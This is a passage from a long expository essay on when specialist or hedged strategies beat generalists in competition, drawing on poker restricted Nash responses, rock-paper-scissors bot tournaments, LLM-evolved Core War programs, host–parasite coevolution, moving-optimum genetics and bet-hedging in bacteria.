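This is positive only while *q* is below 20%, so a player should prefer paper to the equal mix only when more than 80% sure that the rival still has its old habit. In general, a specialist that gains *g* over the safe strategy when it is right and loses *l* when it is wrong breaks even when its chance of being wrong is *g*/(*g* + *l*). This break-even chance is 50% against a rival that always plays rock, but only 9% against one that plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, so small weaknesses are rarely worth exploiting.

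A player can also specialize partly, for example by playing paper in some games and the equal mix in the rest. This reduces winnings and risk in the same proportion, but a better compromise exists.

| Strategy | Earns against the rival's habit | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper in a third of games, equal mix in the rest | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Rock a third of the time, paper two thirds | 0.167 | 0.333 |
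| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The mix of rock and paper earns twice as much as the obvious compromise at the same risk, and two thirds as much as the specialist at a third of the risk. It leaves out scissors, the one move that loses to the rival's habit. It keeps some rock, which earns nothing against the habit but beats the scissors that a rival would use against paper. If the rival may have switched to the most damaging reply, always playing paper is best when the chance of a switch is below 11%, the mix of rock and paper is best between 11% and 33%, and the equal mix is best above that.

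### Hedged specialists in poker

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a way to compute such compromises for poker. They used two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, the players share five more, and every raise has a fixed size. They measured winnings in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller of the game's two bet sizes. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

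They first built plain specialists against seven poker programs. For each program, they recorded millions of hands against an opponent that calls or raises at random and never folds, counted what the program did in each kind of situation, and computed the best response to those counts. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they treated similar hands as identical, which left a simplified game of about 6.5 billion states.

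Each specialist beat the program it was made for and usually lost to the others. The clearest example is A60, a failed experiment in aggressive play. Its specialist won 2,170 millibets a hand from it, nearly three times what A60 would have lost by folding every hand, but the other six specialists all lost to A60, by 48 to 557 millibets a hand. Even a slight change in the opponent reduced a specialist's winnings. S1239 and S1399 differ only in how many steps the algorithm that computed them ran, but the specialist against S1399 won about 30% less from S1239 than S1239's own specialist did.

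Specialists can also take a lot of data to build. Johanson (2007), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, reports that 10,000 observed hands were enough to defeat A80, another weak program. A specialist against S2298, which plays close to an equilibrium, needed 600,000 hands just to break even. The choice of hands mattered too. Recordings of PsOpti4 playing itself were of little use because they missed one of its weaknesses. PsOpti4 allows for at most three bets in a round, so a fourth never occurs in self-play. When another opponent makes a fourth bet, PsOpti4 leaves it out of its count of the pot.

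The solution of Johanson and colleagues, the restricted Nash response, builds doubt about the opponent into the game:

1. Make a model of how the opponent plays.
2. Change the game so that in each hand the opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and may otherwise play however it likes. The player can't see which of the two is happening.
3. Compute the Nash equilibrium of the changed game and use the player's half of it.

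The restricted Nash response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* = 0 and a best response to the model when *p* = 1. In the rock-paper-scissors example, it is the mix of rock and paper for every *p* between two thirds and eight ninths.

Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response without also being more exploitable. In the changed game, a player's average payoff is *p* times its winnings against the model, plus (1 − *p*) times its result against the opponent best suited to beat it. If another strategy were at least as safe and won more from the model, it would have a higher payoff in the changed game, and the equilibrium strategy would not be a best response, as it must be. Researchers had already defined the best strategy within a given safety limit, but had computed it only for rock-paper-scissors. A restricted Nash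 response for poker took less than a day to compute on one processor of the time.

Varying *p* produces a curve of winnings against exploitability. Johanson and colleagues plotted this curve for PsOpti4 and A80, with exploitability reaching several thousand millibets a hand, and found it "highly concave". As exploitability increases, winnings rise steeply at first and then flatten out. A player can therefore move back from a full best response and remove most of its exploitability while giving up little of its winnings.

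Some of this follows from the mathematics alone. If a player flips a coin to choose between two strategies, its winnings against the model are the average of theirs, and its exploitability is at most the average, because one opponent has to do well against both. The curve of best compromises therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. The poker experiments show how far above the line it bulges. It probably bulges for the same reason as in rock-paper-scissors, where the first steps toward specializing remove the moves that do worst against the rival, and only the last steps give up the moves that protect the player.

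Johanson and colleagues then chose *p* for each of the seven opponents so that the response was exploitable by about 100 millibets a hand, and played full games. The table gives winnings in millibets per hand. The equilibrium player is a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium of the simplified game.

| Opponent | Equilibrium player | Best response | Restricted Nash response |
|---|---|---|---|
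| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 |

Against the three strongest opponents, at the bottom of the table, the hedged strategies won about as much as the full specialists. Against A60 and A80 they won almost three quarters less than the specialists, but still six or seven times as much as the equilibrium player. The hedged strategies were also less sensitive to small errors in the model. Against S1239, the hedged strategy made for S1399 won only 6 millibets a hand less than the one made for S1239.

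We can work out from these results how sure a player needs to be of its opponent. Suppose the player has some chance of meeting the target, and otherwise is equally likely to meet any of the other six programs or the equilibrium player.

| Strategy | Wins against its target | Average against the other seven | Beats the equilibrium player if the chance of meeting the target is above |
|---|---|---|---|
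| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 20% |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | 7 | 8% |
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 69% |
| Restricted Nash response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 37 | 31% |

The figures for PsOpti4 are rough because its matches were shorter, with results accurate only to about 20 millibets. Still, hedging cuts the required confidence by more than half in both cases. A full specialist against PsOpti4 is better than the hedged one only if the player is about 80% sure of meeting PsOpti4.

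Hedging does not remove the need to know the opponent. Averaged over all eight programs, the seven hedged strategies won between 43 and 78 millibets a hand, with a mean of 56, the same as the equilibrium player. A hedged specialist gives up little against the wrong opponent, but it still has to meet the right one to win extra.

A player that can't tell in advance whom it will meet could carry several specialists and learn during the match which one works. Johanson and colleagues built one team of four full specialists and another of four hedged ones, with an algorithm that favored whichever member had been winning. In 1,000-hand matches against the four programs the specialists were built to beat, both teams won more on average than the equilibrium player, but the full specialists got all of their advantage from A80. A more realistic test used two programs that none of the specialists had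 been built to beat. They came from other developers and had placed second and third in a 2006 competition. Against these, the hedged team won more than the equilibrium player and the full specialists did poorly, though two programs are a small sample.

### Rankings that depend on who enters

Johanson remarks that a program that wins a lot from weak opponents could lose to every strong one and still win a tournament decided by total winnings. The best design for such a tournament therefore depends on how many weak programs enter.

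Rock-paper-scissors tournaments show this well because no move is better than another. Darse Billings ran two for computer programs in the early 2000s, with matches of 1,000 rounds. The programs could see the history of the match but not who they were playing. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) evaluates 43 of these programs, including some that are bad on purpose, such as one that always plays rock. It scores each program by its average winnings per match against the whole group and by its average loss to whichever of the 43 did best against it.

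| Program | Average winnings per match | Loss to its worst opponent in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Equal mix | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

No opponent can beat the equal mix on average. It still came out at 9 in the last column because the worst of 43 noisy results is bound to look a little bad. Greenberg and Iocaine Powder, the winners of the two competitions, were therefore about as safe as the equal mix against these opponents, and they won far more. Iocaine Powder keeps several predictions of the opponent's next move, including a random guess, and derives six replies from each. Some of these replies assume that the opponent has anticipated the simpler ones. It then plays whichever reply would have done best so far. In effect, it specializes anew in each match and can go back to guessing when nothing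 works.

Phasenbott won almost as much as Iocaine Powder, but one opponent in the group beat it by 112 points a match. When Lanctot and colleagues subtracted each program's worst loss from its average winnings, Phasenbott fell from third to seventh among the ten best programs. Even this score understates the risks, because the 43 programs don't include every possible attacker. Learning programs trained to beat each of them usually found larger weaknesses, much as new attackers did against the Go defenders.

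Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much a learner's success depends on familiar opponents. A neural network trained against all 43 programs won about 220 points a match. They then trained it on 33 programs and tested it on the other ten, using 50 different choices of the ten. It won 120 to 130 points a match, so more than 40% of its original winnings came from knowing those particular opponents. The rest carried over to unfamiliar programs, so the network had learned something general about how programmers write rock-paper-scissors bots.

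The best learner used the idea behind the restricted Nash response. It trained in some matches against a program from the group and in others against another learner of its own kind that looked for its weaknesses. It won 258 points a match and lost 11 to its worst opponent, which placed it between Iocaine Powder and the third-ranked program. A learner trained only to be hard to beat roughly achieved that, but won nothing from the weak programs.

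In the supplement to *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, Deng, Xu and colleagues compare rankings from two tournaments with different sets of players. They built 18 types of player, from simple rules to neural networks, and ran the first tournament ten times with three versions of each type, in matches of 500 rounds. The three versions of a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from round to round, took the first three places. An actor-critic learner, which adjusts its play by trial and error, took places seven to nine. In a smaller tournament of 19 players with nearly the same 18 types, the actor-critic learner won with 3,985 points and the recurrent network came second with 933. The two rankings of the 18 types had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean the same order.

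The weakest players account for much of such shifts. Every point one player wins is lost by another, and in the large tournament the three versions of one decision-tree program lost between 17,000 and 20,000 points each, which gave a large advantage to whoever exploited them best. When Deng and colleagues removed the two most exploitable types and ran a tournament among nine stronger players, the recurrent network won again, but with only 825 points. The actor-critic learner came third with 146, and its score varied so much between runs that its true position could be well above or below that.

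Another ranking of the 18 types used simulated evolution, in which players that do better against the current population tend to replace the others. A player that chooses at random came first, with 11.2% of the simulated population over time, compared with 9.9% for the actor-critic learner that had won the tournament on points. Random play never wins much, but it also never loses badly to any opponent, which was enough to put it first here.

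Deng and colleagues counted 177 three-way cycles among the 18 types and take them as evidence that competition was nontransitive. That is about 22% of the 816 possible trios, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. In 168 of the cycles, at least one win was by less than 16 points in 500 rounds. The average of ten matches between two random players is typically 6 points away from zero, so some of these cycles are probably noise. The change of winner is better evidence that the field matters, because the actor-critic learner's lead in the smaller tournament was too large to be luck.

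### Breeding generalists in Core War

Poker players can calculate how to hedge because they can compute a best response. Nobody can compute one for computer programs that fight each other, so the only way to find a robust program may be to evolve it. Kumar and colleagues tried this in Core War.

A Core War program, or warrior, runs in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, and the programs take turns running one step each. Any program can overwrite any cell, including another program's code, and crashes when it runs a cell that holds only data. Some warriors scatter such cells through memory, some copy themselves faster than an opponent can destroy them, and some search for the opponent before attacking. A battle lasts up to 80,000 steps. At each step, the surviving programs split a fixed amount of points equally, so a warrior scores by staying alive and scores more when others crash. In a duel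 with two points at stake, a warrior that kills its opponent halfway through gets 1.5 and its opponent gets 0.5.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, replaced random mutation. It received the rules and an existing warrior, which it tried to improve. The search sorted warriors by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best one of each kind. This preserved odd, mediocre warriors that might later lead to good ones. When Kumar and colleagues kept only the best warrior overall, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

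The fixed-target specialists from the opening section came from a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of the 294 human-written warriors. Without any search, a model-written warrior beat 1.7% of the human ones on average, and 22.1% of the human ones lost to at least one of eight attempts. Together, the specialists beat 89.1% and beat or tied 96.3%, while the average specialist alone managed 27.9%. The collective figures count a win or tie if any one specialist achieved it. To do as well in a real contest, a player would have to know which specialist to send, as the poker teams had to work out during the match.

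For the moving-target rounds, Kumar and colleagues started from 96 human-written warriors and bred a line of champions from each. They varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face, from only the latest to the full history of ten. They tested each champion in duels with 317 human-written warriors and defined its generality as the share it beat or tied.

Warriors became more general over the rounds, regardless of how many past champions they faced. Facing ten past champions instead of one reduced three-way cycles among champions by 77%. One of the best warriors beat 80% of the human warriors and beat or tied 85%. Another combined the standard strategies of copying itself and scattering data cells.

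A long memory of past rivals was therefore not necessary for breeding generalists here, although it did reduce cycling. Even a line that faced only its latest champion met a new opponent every round, so a trick that worked against just one opponent was soon worthless. Every round also started its search from all the earlier champions, so later warriors built on more search, and some of the gain may come from that.

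The 96 lines also became more alike in behavior. Warriors from different lines increasingly did well and badly against the same opponents, though their code stayed as different as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this with eyes, which evolved separately in insects and mammals. The tendency is weak, appearing only in averages over many lines, and at the measured rate full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds. Each line also changed more slowly over time, partly because the method makes each new champion a smaller part of the opposition than the one before.

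The experiment has other limits. The old champions are frozen, so each new warrior adapts to opponents that can't adapt in return. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once, to better match real competition. They used one small language model, although larger ones did not do noticeably better in early tests. The human warriors are a sample of what people happened to write, and none was written to beat the evolved champions. A warrior that beats 80% of them could still have a weakness that a determined attacker would find, as happened with KataGo.

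### What breadth costs bacteria

Core War warriors became more general over successive rounds. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them also became more general at first, but this trend did not continue.

In 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey reported an experiment in which the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and one of its viruses evolved together for several hundred bacterial generations. They tested bacteria against viruses from different times and found an arms race in which the bacteria became resistant to a wider range of viruses and the viruses became able to infect a wider range of bacteria. Separate populations that had started from identical stocks also diverged. The bacteria were better adapted to their own viruses than to those of other populations, so some of their adaptation was specialized even as their resistance broadened.

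Alex Hall and colleagues followed the same species for longer and reported in 2011 that the arms race slowed down. Fluctuating selection, in which particular types rise and fall as their enemies adapt to them, continued and became relatively more important. Hall and colleagues attribute the change to the growing disadvantages of being a generalist, since the more viruses a bacterium resists, or the more hosts a virus infects, the worse it does in other ways. They suggest that arms races may commonly give way to fluctuating selection, because generality also has drawbacks in many other organisms.

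For example, suppose that four virus strains are equally common, that infection by any of them reduces a bacterium's growth by 10%, and that resistance to each strain reduces it by *c*. Resisting all four reduces growth by 4*c*, so it is worthwhile if *c* is below 2.5%, and the bacteria should become generalists. If *c* is 3%, resistance to a strain is worthwhile only while that strain makes up more than 30% of the viruses, and none of the four equal strains does. But if one strain passes 30%, resistance to it spreads, the strain declines, and the bacteria are then better off without the resistance. A small rise in *c* therefore turns steady progress into fluctuation.

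The example also shows how bacteria differ from the Core War champions. In the full version of the Core War experiment, every past rival remained in the arena with equal weight, so a defense against an old rival never became useless. In a flask, viruses that can no longer infect anything die out, and a defense against them that reduces fitness then has no benefit. Even defenses that don't reduce fitness can disappear, as when yeast lost its immunity to a toxin that was no longer produced. However, the Core War lines that faced only their latest champion also became more general, which complicates this contrast. Perhaps generality carried little fitness penalty in Core War, at least over the number of rounds that Kumar and colleagues ran.

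### When each side wins

If a generalist has to give up *k* per game to be safe against everyone, it earns −*k* instead of zero in the rock-paper-scissors example. Paper is then the better choice as long as the chance of a switch is below (0.25 + *k*)/1.25. This threshold rises from the original 20% at *k* = 0 to 28% at *k* = 0.1 and 40% at *k* = 0.25.

Specialists therefore do best where the rival is known and has a large weakness, and where breadth takes a lot of resources. They also do well in a field with many weak entrants, since the gains from exploiting weak players can outweigh losses to strong ones. Fragile specialists can still be useful if somebody else bears the consequences, as with AlphaStar's exploiters, which only had to beat the rest of the league.

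Generalists do best when a competitor doesn't know whom it will meet, or when its opponents are looking for its weaknesses. They also do better when a single heavy loss would end the contest, because average results over many games then matter little. Among players of similar strength, a specialist has little to gain. Against S2298, the poker program closest to an equilibrium, the best response won only 33 millibets a hand.

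Most competitors are somewhere in between, and against them the evidence favors hedging. The hedged poker strategies were never far behind the equilibrium player against strangers and clearly beat it when the model was right. The best rock-paper-scissors programs made a new bet in each match and could drop it when it failed. An agent that redesigns itself can copy this by keeping a sound general design and specializing against a particular rival only as far as its confidence allows. The longer its redesign lag, the less confident it can be, because the rival is more likely to have changed before the new design is ready.

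## How fast an agent must change for change to pay

An agent that takes three months to redesign itself has plenty of time if its rivals take ten years to change, but is always out of date if they change every month. Whether redesign helps therefore depends on how long it takes relative to how fast the rivals change. When the rivals move in a cycle, a late response can even be worse than none, because by then they may have reached the strategy that beats it.

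### A quarter of a cycle

The disc game, a purely cyclic contest in which each strategy is a point on a disc, shows how late an agent can change its strategy and still benefit. The rule that follows is an illustration derived from that game and is not a finding about any real contest.

A strategy's average payoff in the disc game depends only on the average position of its rivals. The best response is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from that position, and it earns the full gain, *G*. Suppose that the rivals gradually switch to whatever is winning, so that their average position also moves clockwise and circles the center once in a period *T*. An agent observes the rivals and, after a redesign lag *d*, competes with the best response to what it saw. By then the rivals have moved through an angle of 2π*d*/*T* towards the new design, which earns:

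*G* × cos(2π*d*/*T*)

The center of the disc, which represents the equal mix, always earns zero. The new design therefore beats the equal mix if the lag is under a quarter of the period. After exactly a quarter, the rivals' average position lies in the same direction as the design, so the design also earns zero. After half a period, the rivals' average position is the worst for the design, and the agent loses *G*.

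With a period of 12 months, the figures look like this:

| Redesign lag | Payoff at launch, as a share of *G* | Most that one design can earn in total, in months of full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.91 |
| 1 month | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 2 months | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| 3 months | 0 | 0 |
| 4 months | −0.5 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the agent drops the design when it is three months out of date and returns to the equal mix. The total falls faster than the payoff at launch because a late design starts with a lower payoff and is used for less time.

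Keeping a design too long has the same effect as launching it late. A design launched one month after the observation behind it and kept for four months is between one and five months out of date while in use. It loses in the last two months what it won in the first two, so its average gain is zero before costs. A design yields a net gain only if its average age while in use, counted from the observation behind it, is less than a quarter of the cycle's period.

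Redesign costs tighten the limit. With a lag of one month, no design can earn more than 0.95 months of full gain, so a redesign that costs more than that is never worthwhile. If it costs half a month of full gain, replacing the design every two months leaves about 0.23*G* a month, while replacing it every month leaves about 0.20*G*, even though the designs are fresher.

The most important assumption is that the rivals do not react to this agent in particular. That is reasonable for one small competitor among many, but not in a duel or for a market leader. If a rival can study a design and beat it within a month, the design is useless after a month, however long the general cycle takes. For example, the professionals who played ROA-Star began to catch up with it within a series of twenty games.

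The rule also assumes that the cycle has a constant speed and size, that the agent sees its rivals accurately and finds the exact best response, and that no design is stronger overall. If a redesign also adds general strength equal to half of *G*, it is worthwhile with a lag of up to four months instead of three. In a pure arms race, a late improvement gains less than an early one but still beats the old design.

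An agent that knew the period of the cycle could aim at where its rivals will be at launch instead of where they are now, and the lag would no longer matter. But the agent loses if its forecast is off by more than a quarter of a cycle. If its estimate of the period is 10% off, the forecast error reaches a quarter of a cycle after about two and a half cycles.

### Parasites from the past and the future

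Parasites chase their hosts in much the same way, and biologists have arrived at nearly the same formula. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, consider hosts and parasites that each come in two types. The shares of the host types rise and fall in a regular wave, and the parasites' shares follow some way behind. If the lag is *d* and the period is *T*, the average share of hosts that parasites can infect is:

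1/2 + *a* × cos(2π*d*/*T*)

Here *a* depends on how large the swings are. Parasites do better than chance only if they lag by less than a quarter of a cycle.

Biologists can distinguish an arms race from a cycle with time-shift experiments, which use stored samples to expose hosts to parasites from earlier, the same and later times. In an arms race, the later the parasites lived, the better they do against a given host, while in a cycle their success rises and falls. Gandon and colleagues point out that the two patterns look the same over short intervals, so an experiment has to cover a long enough time to tell them apart.

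Pond sediment can preserve past generations of hosts and parasites without a freezer. The bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa* infects the water flea *Daphnia magna* and stops it from reproducing, and dormant forms of both settle in the sediment. In *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores from a Belgian pond and cut them into two-centimeter layers, each covering two to four years, with the oldest at most about 39 years old. They hatched water fleas from each layer and exposed them to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

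Parasites infected 65% of water fleas from their own layer, compared with 55% for parasites from the layer below and 57% for parasites from the layer above. The parasites had therefore adapted to the hosts living at the same time, but a few years later their descendants had lost much of their advantage against those hosts. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons, and better than future ones in 11 of 13.

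The overall effect was barely statistically significant. It was clearer in the first core, where Decaestecker and colleagues had three parasite samples per layer. In the second core, with only one sample per layer, it was not significant. They suspect that single samples varied too much, which is plausible, but the evidence still comes mainly from one core from one pond.

A lagging parasite should do best against hosts from slightly before its own time, so it is odd that contemporary parasites did best. Decaestecker and colleagues attributed this to averaging, since each layer mixes 10 to 20 generations of water fleas. Gandon and colleagues disagree because, in their model, averaging flattens the wave without changing its shape, and the result depends on the spacing between samples. Contemporary parasites do best if the spacing is more than twice the lag and less than the cycle length minus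 twice the lag. With a 12-year cycle and a two-year lag, the spacing would have to be between four and eight years. No spacing works if the lag exceeds a quarter of the cycle, so Gandon and colleagues conclude that the pond's parasites were following their hosts closely. This inference depends on a very simple model and only three points in time per layer.

Over the decades, the parasites' ability to infect hosts showed no trend, but they came to produce more spores and to reduce their hosts' fertility further. One part of a design can therefore keep improving while another cycles, perhaps because different genes control them.

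### A target that keeps moving away

Sometimes the best design shifts steadily in one direction. Geneticists study this with the moving-optimum model, which Lynch and Lande analyzed and Bürger and Lynch developed further in 1995. In the model, the best value of a trait, such as a bird's egg-laying date, moves by *k* per generation. Fitness falls away on both sides of that value in a bell-shaped curve. *V*ₛ, the square of the curve's width, is large when selection is weak.

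Suppose that the population's average is a distance *L* behind the optimum. Each generation, selection moves the average forward by about *V*ɢ × *L*/*V*ₛ, where *V*ɢ is the genetic variance of the trait. At first the optimum pulls away, but as the gap widens selection gets stronger, until the population moves as fast as the optimum. The lag then stays constant at:

*L* = *k* × *V*ₛ/*V*ɢ

The population evolves as fast as the optimum moves but stays behind it, and the fitness it loses as a result is its lag load. In the following example, the trait is measured in standard deviations, *V*ɢ is 0.5, *V*ₛ is 20, and a population with no lag would leave 1.5 surviving offspring per individual.

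| Speed of the optimum per generation | Steady lag | Fitness lost to the lag | Offspring per individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1.0 | 2% | 1.46 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 10% | 1.36 |
| 0.10 | 4.0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| 0.12 | 4.8 | 44% | 0.84 |

Doubling the speed roughly quadruples the lag load, as long as the load is small. The critical speed, here about 0.10, is the speed at which each individual leaves exactly one offspring. Above it the population shrinks, and a small population loses genetic variation, which increases the lag further. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, stress that such a population usually dies out because all its members, including the best adapted, are too far from the optimum. Lack of variation is not usually the cause, since variation runs short only near the end.

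Weak selection can be more dangerous than strong selection. If *V*ₛ doubles to 40 in the example, the same lag does less harm, but the population also responds half as strongly. At a speed of 0.10 the lag doubles to 8, and individuals leave only 0.67 offspring on average. An agent that redesigns itself only when its results get worse runs the same risk if its results worsen slowly as it falls behind. Kopp and Matuszewski add that very strong selection is also harmful, because even ordinary variation around the average then lowers fitness, and that populations under weak selection tend to have more genetic variation, which may make up for their slower response.

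Bürger and Lynch estimated that real populations can sustain change of at most about 10% of a standard deviation per generation, and perhaps much less. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, put the limit at 2–4%. They simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals, with traits and selection drawn from data on natural populations. Only about 5% survived all 240,000 generations of steady change, and the median population died out after 141. The median survival time is a poor guide to nature, because many of the simulated optima moved by about a standard deviation per generation or more. The 2–4% limit is more reliable, since it comes from the survivors and agrees fairly well with the theory and long-term field studies.

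Populations can change faster for a while. During one drought, the average beak size of a population of Darwin's finches grew by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85% of the birds died.

In the moving-optimum model, following slowly is still better than standing still, because a population that does not move falls further behind every generation. This is no longer true when the optimum jumps at random. Kopp and Matuszewski note that a population's response to one generation's conditions is then likely to be wrong for the next. A slow follower can have the same problem when the optimum cycles.

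### When rivals' changes keep each other going

In the moving-optimum model, the optimum's speed is an input. But if rivals move the optimum, its speed depends partly on how the population evolves. In 1984, Nils Stenseth and John Maynard Smith asked whether such coevolution continues or settles into stasis.

A simple illustration, separate from their model, shows what the answer can depend on. Suppose that whenever one of two rivals takes a step, the other has to take *b* steps to make up for it. If *b* is 0.5, one step leads to half a step in reply, then a quarter, and so on. Together the rivals take two steps in all, then stop until an outside change, such as a shift in climate, disturbs them again. If *b* is 1, every step leads to another of the same size, and coevolution continues at a constant pace. Van Valen's picture, in which one species' gain is always its rivals' loss, resembles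 this case. If *b* is greater than 1, the steps get larger until one side reaches a limit or dies out.

In experiments, bacteria and the viruses that infect them sometimes keep coevolving and sometimes stop. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* (Dennehy, 2012) describes a six-month experiment in which a marine bacterium and its virus went through at least four rounds of adaptation and counteradaptation. In many other experiments, the bacteria became resistant and the virus did not overcome their resistance. A bacterium can often become resistant by losing the surface molecule that a virus attaches to, but the virus then has to gain a new ability, which is much harder. By one estimate, a virus able to infect the resistant bacteria would take more than seven years to appear in a small laboratory culture, a redesign lag too long for the virus to keep up.

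Sometimes only one side stops improving. In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) grew a bacterium for 12 days with one or both of two closely related viruses. They used time-shift tests to compare bacteria and viruses from days 4, 8 and 12. When the bacteria faced one virus, both sides kept improving. When they faced two, the viruses kept improving, but the bacteria gained no further resistance after day 4.

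The bacteria probably could not resist both viruses with the same mutations. None of the bacteria that became resistant to the second virus alone could resist the first, and only about half of those resistant to the first could resist the second. Averaged over the three days, 91% of the bacteria still resisted the viruses living alongside them, but this share was falling. How fast a competitor can change therefore depends partly on how many different rivals it must adapt to at once.

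In nature, coevolution can last far longer than any experiment. Research at the University of Basel, summarized in AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (2024), found that it can continue without interruption for many millions of years.

### Sensing a change or preparing for it

A competitor that can't redesign itself quickly enough can keep several designs in use, so that one of them is ready when conditions change. In a population of *E. coli*, for example, a few cells switch at random into a slow-growing state in which antibiotics are less likely to kill them. These cells can survive a long treatment even if no cell detected it in advance.

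In 2005, two researchers at Rockefeller University worked out when switching at random is better than sensing a change and responding to it. In their model, the environment jumps at random between several states, and a different type of cell grows fastest in each. In a sensing population, cells detect the new state and switch to the right type, but their sensory machinery slows their growth all the time. In a diversifying population, cells have no sensors and switch type at random, at rates that don't depend on the current state. Most cells are the type that grows fastest in the current state, and a few are of each other type. When the state changes, the few cells already suited to the new state outgrow the rest.

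The best switching rates for the diversifying population are:

rate of switching from type *j* to type *i* = *b*ᵢⱼ/τⱼ

Here *b*ᵢⱼ is the probability that state *i* follows state *j*, and τⱼ is how long state *j* lasts on average. If a state lasts 50 hours on average, and state A follows it 80% of the time and state B 20%, cells suited to that state should switch to A's type at 1.6% an hour and to B's type at 0.4%. Natural selection can produce these rates without any cell sensing its environment.

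Switching at the wrong rates can make a population much smaller. Suppose the environment has three states and each is equally likely to lead to either of the others, but the cells switch as if one of the two were nine times as likely as the other. By the researchers' formula, each change of state then shrinks the population by about 40%, on average, relative to one with the right rates.

Sensing is better than random switching if it slows growth by less than:

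(1/τ) × [1 + ln(Δτ/2) − ln(1 + Δ/*H*) + *I*]

This version assumes that all states last equally long on average (τ). Δ is how much faster the right type grows than a wrong one, and *H* is the rate at which sensing cells switch. *I* measures how unpredictable the next state is. It is zero if the next state is certain and ln 4, or about 1.39, if four states are equally likely. If Δ and *H* are both 1 per hour, the highest acceptable costs of sensing, as a share of Δ, are:

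| Average duration of a state | Next state certain | Four equally likely next states |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 13% | 20% |
| 100 hours | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.7% | 0.8% |

A sensor burdens the cell every hour but helps only when the state changes, so it is less worthwhile when changes are rare. It is more worthwhile when the next state is hard to guess. Cells must also respond quickly to what they sense. If sensing cells took an average of 20 hours to switch, as long as the shortest states in the table last, the acceptable burden would fall from 13% to 1.3%.

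The formula assumes that the population has time to adjust before the next change. For faster changes, *Phenotypic switching of populations of cells in a stochastic environment* (2017) reports that a population without sensors does best if it stays with one type. *Phenotypic diversity and population growth in fluctuating environment* (2009) finds that sensing brings no gain when each state of the environment is independent of the one before, because the current state then doesn't help predict the next. In its worked example, when conditions reverse very often, the best strategy is to move organisms out of the type that currently does well, because that type will probably soon do badly.

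The same reasoning applies to an agent among rivals, except that a rival, unlike an antibiotic, can learn how the agent responds and exploit that. Against such rivals, the mix of designs has to be hard to exploit as well as suited to the changes the agent expects.

### When the slower side wins

Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found in *The Red King Effect* that in a mutualism, where two species benefit each other as flowers and pollinators do, the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits. Because it can't change quickly, it is in effect committed to its demands, and its partner has to adjust.

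An example simpler than their model shows how this works. Suppose that members of two species are paired with each other, and each either demands 2 units of a shared benefit or settles for 1. A greedy individual gets 2 from a modest partner and nothing from a greedy one, while a modest individual always gets 1. Greed is therefore the better strategy only if fewer than half of the other species are greedy. If 60% of both species are greedy at the start, a greedy individual gets 0.8 on average and a modest one gets 1, so greed declines in both. The greedy share drops below half first in the faster species. Greed then becomes the better strategy in the slower species, which ends up entirely greedy, while the faster species ends up entirely modest.

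The result depends on how much of each species is greedy at the start. If 40% of each is greedy, greed spreads in both, the faster species becomes mostly greedy first, and the slower one has to give in. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (Gao, Li and Wang, 2015) also found that the advantage can pass between the slower and faster species when the model includes rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners.

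Mutualistic partners can also evolve quickly. In *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*, Rubin and Moreau (2016) sequenced the genomes of three ant species that depend on plant partners and four related species that don't. The genomes of the plant-dependent ants had evolved faster. This suggests that partnership, like parasitism, can push a species to keep changing. It doesn't contradict Bergstrom and Lachmann, who were concerned with how two partners divide the benefits.

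Slowness can be an advantage when both sides lose if they fail to agree, because the faster species gives in to get a small share rather than none. That advantage need not carry over to rivalry, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is no agreement to protect. In such a contest, committing to anything but an equal mix of strategies gives the opponent a fixed target. When bacteria evolved alongside viruses that attack them, selection favored faster change, and the bacteria developed mutation rates 10 to 100 times higher than normal.

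## When becoming a stronger competitor leaves one worse off

A redesign can fail because rivals respond to it or because it arrives too late, but it can also fail when it works as planned and no rival changes its design. In a nontransitive cycle, a type that gets better at beating its victim may become rarer, because the victim was also limiting the competitor that beats the improved type.

### Survival of the weakest

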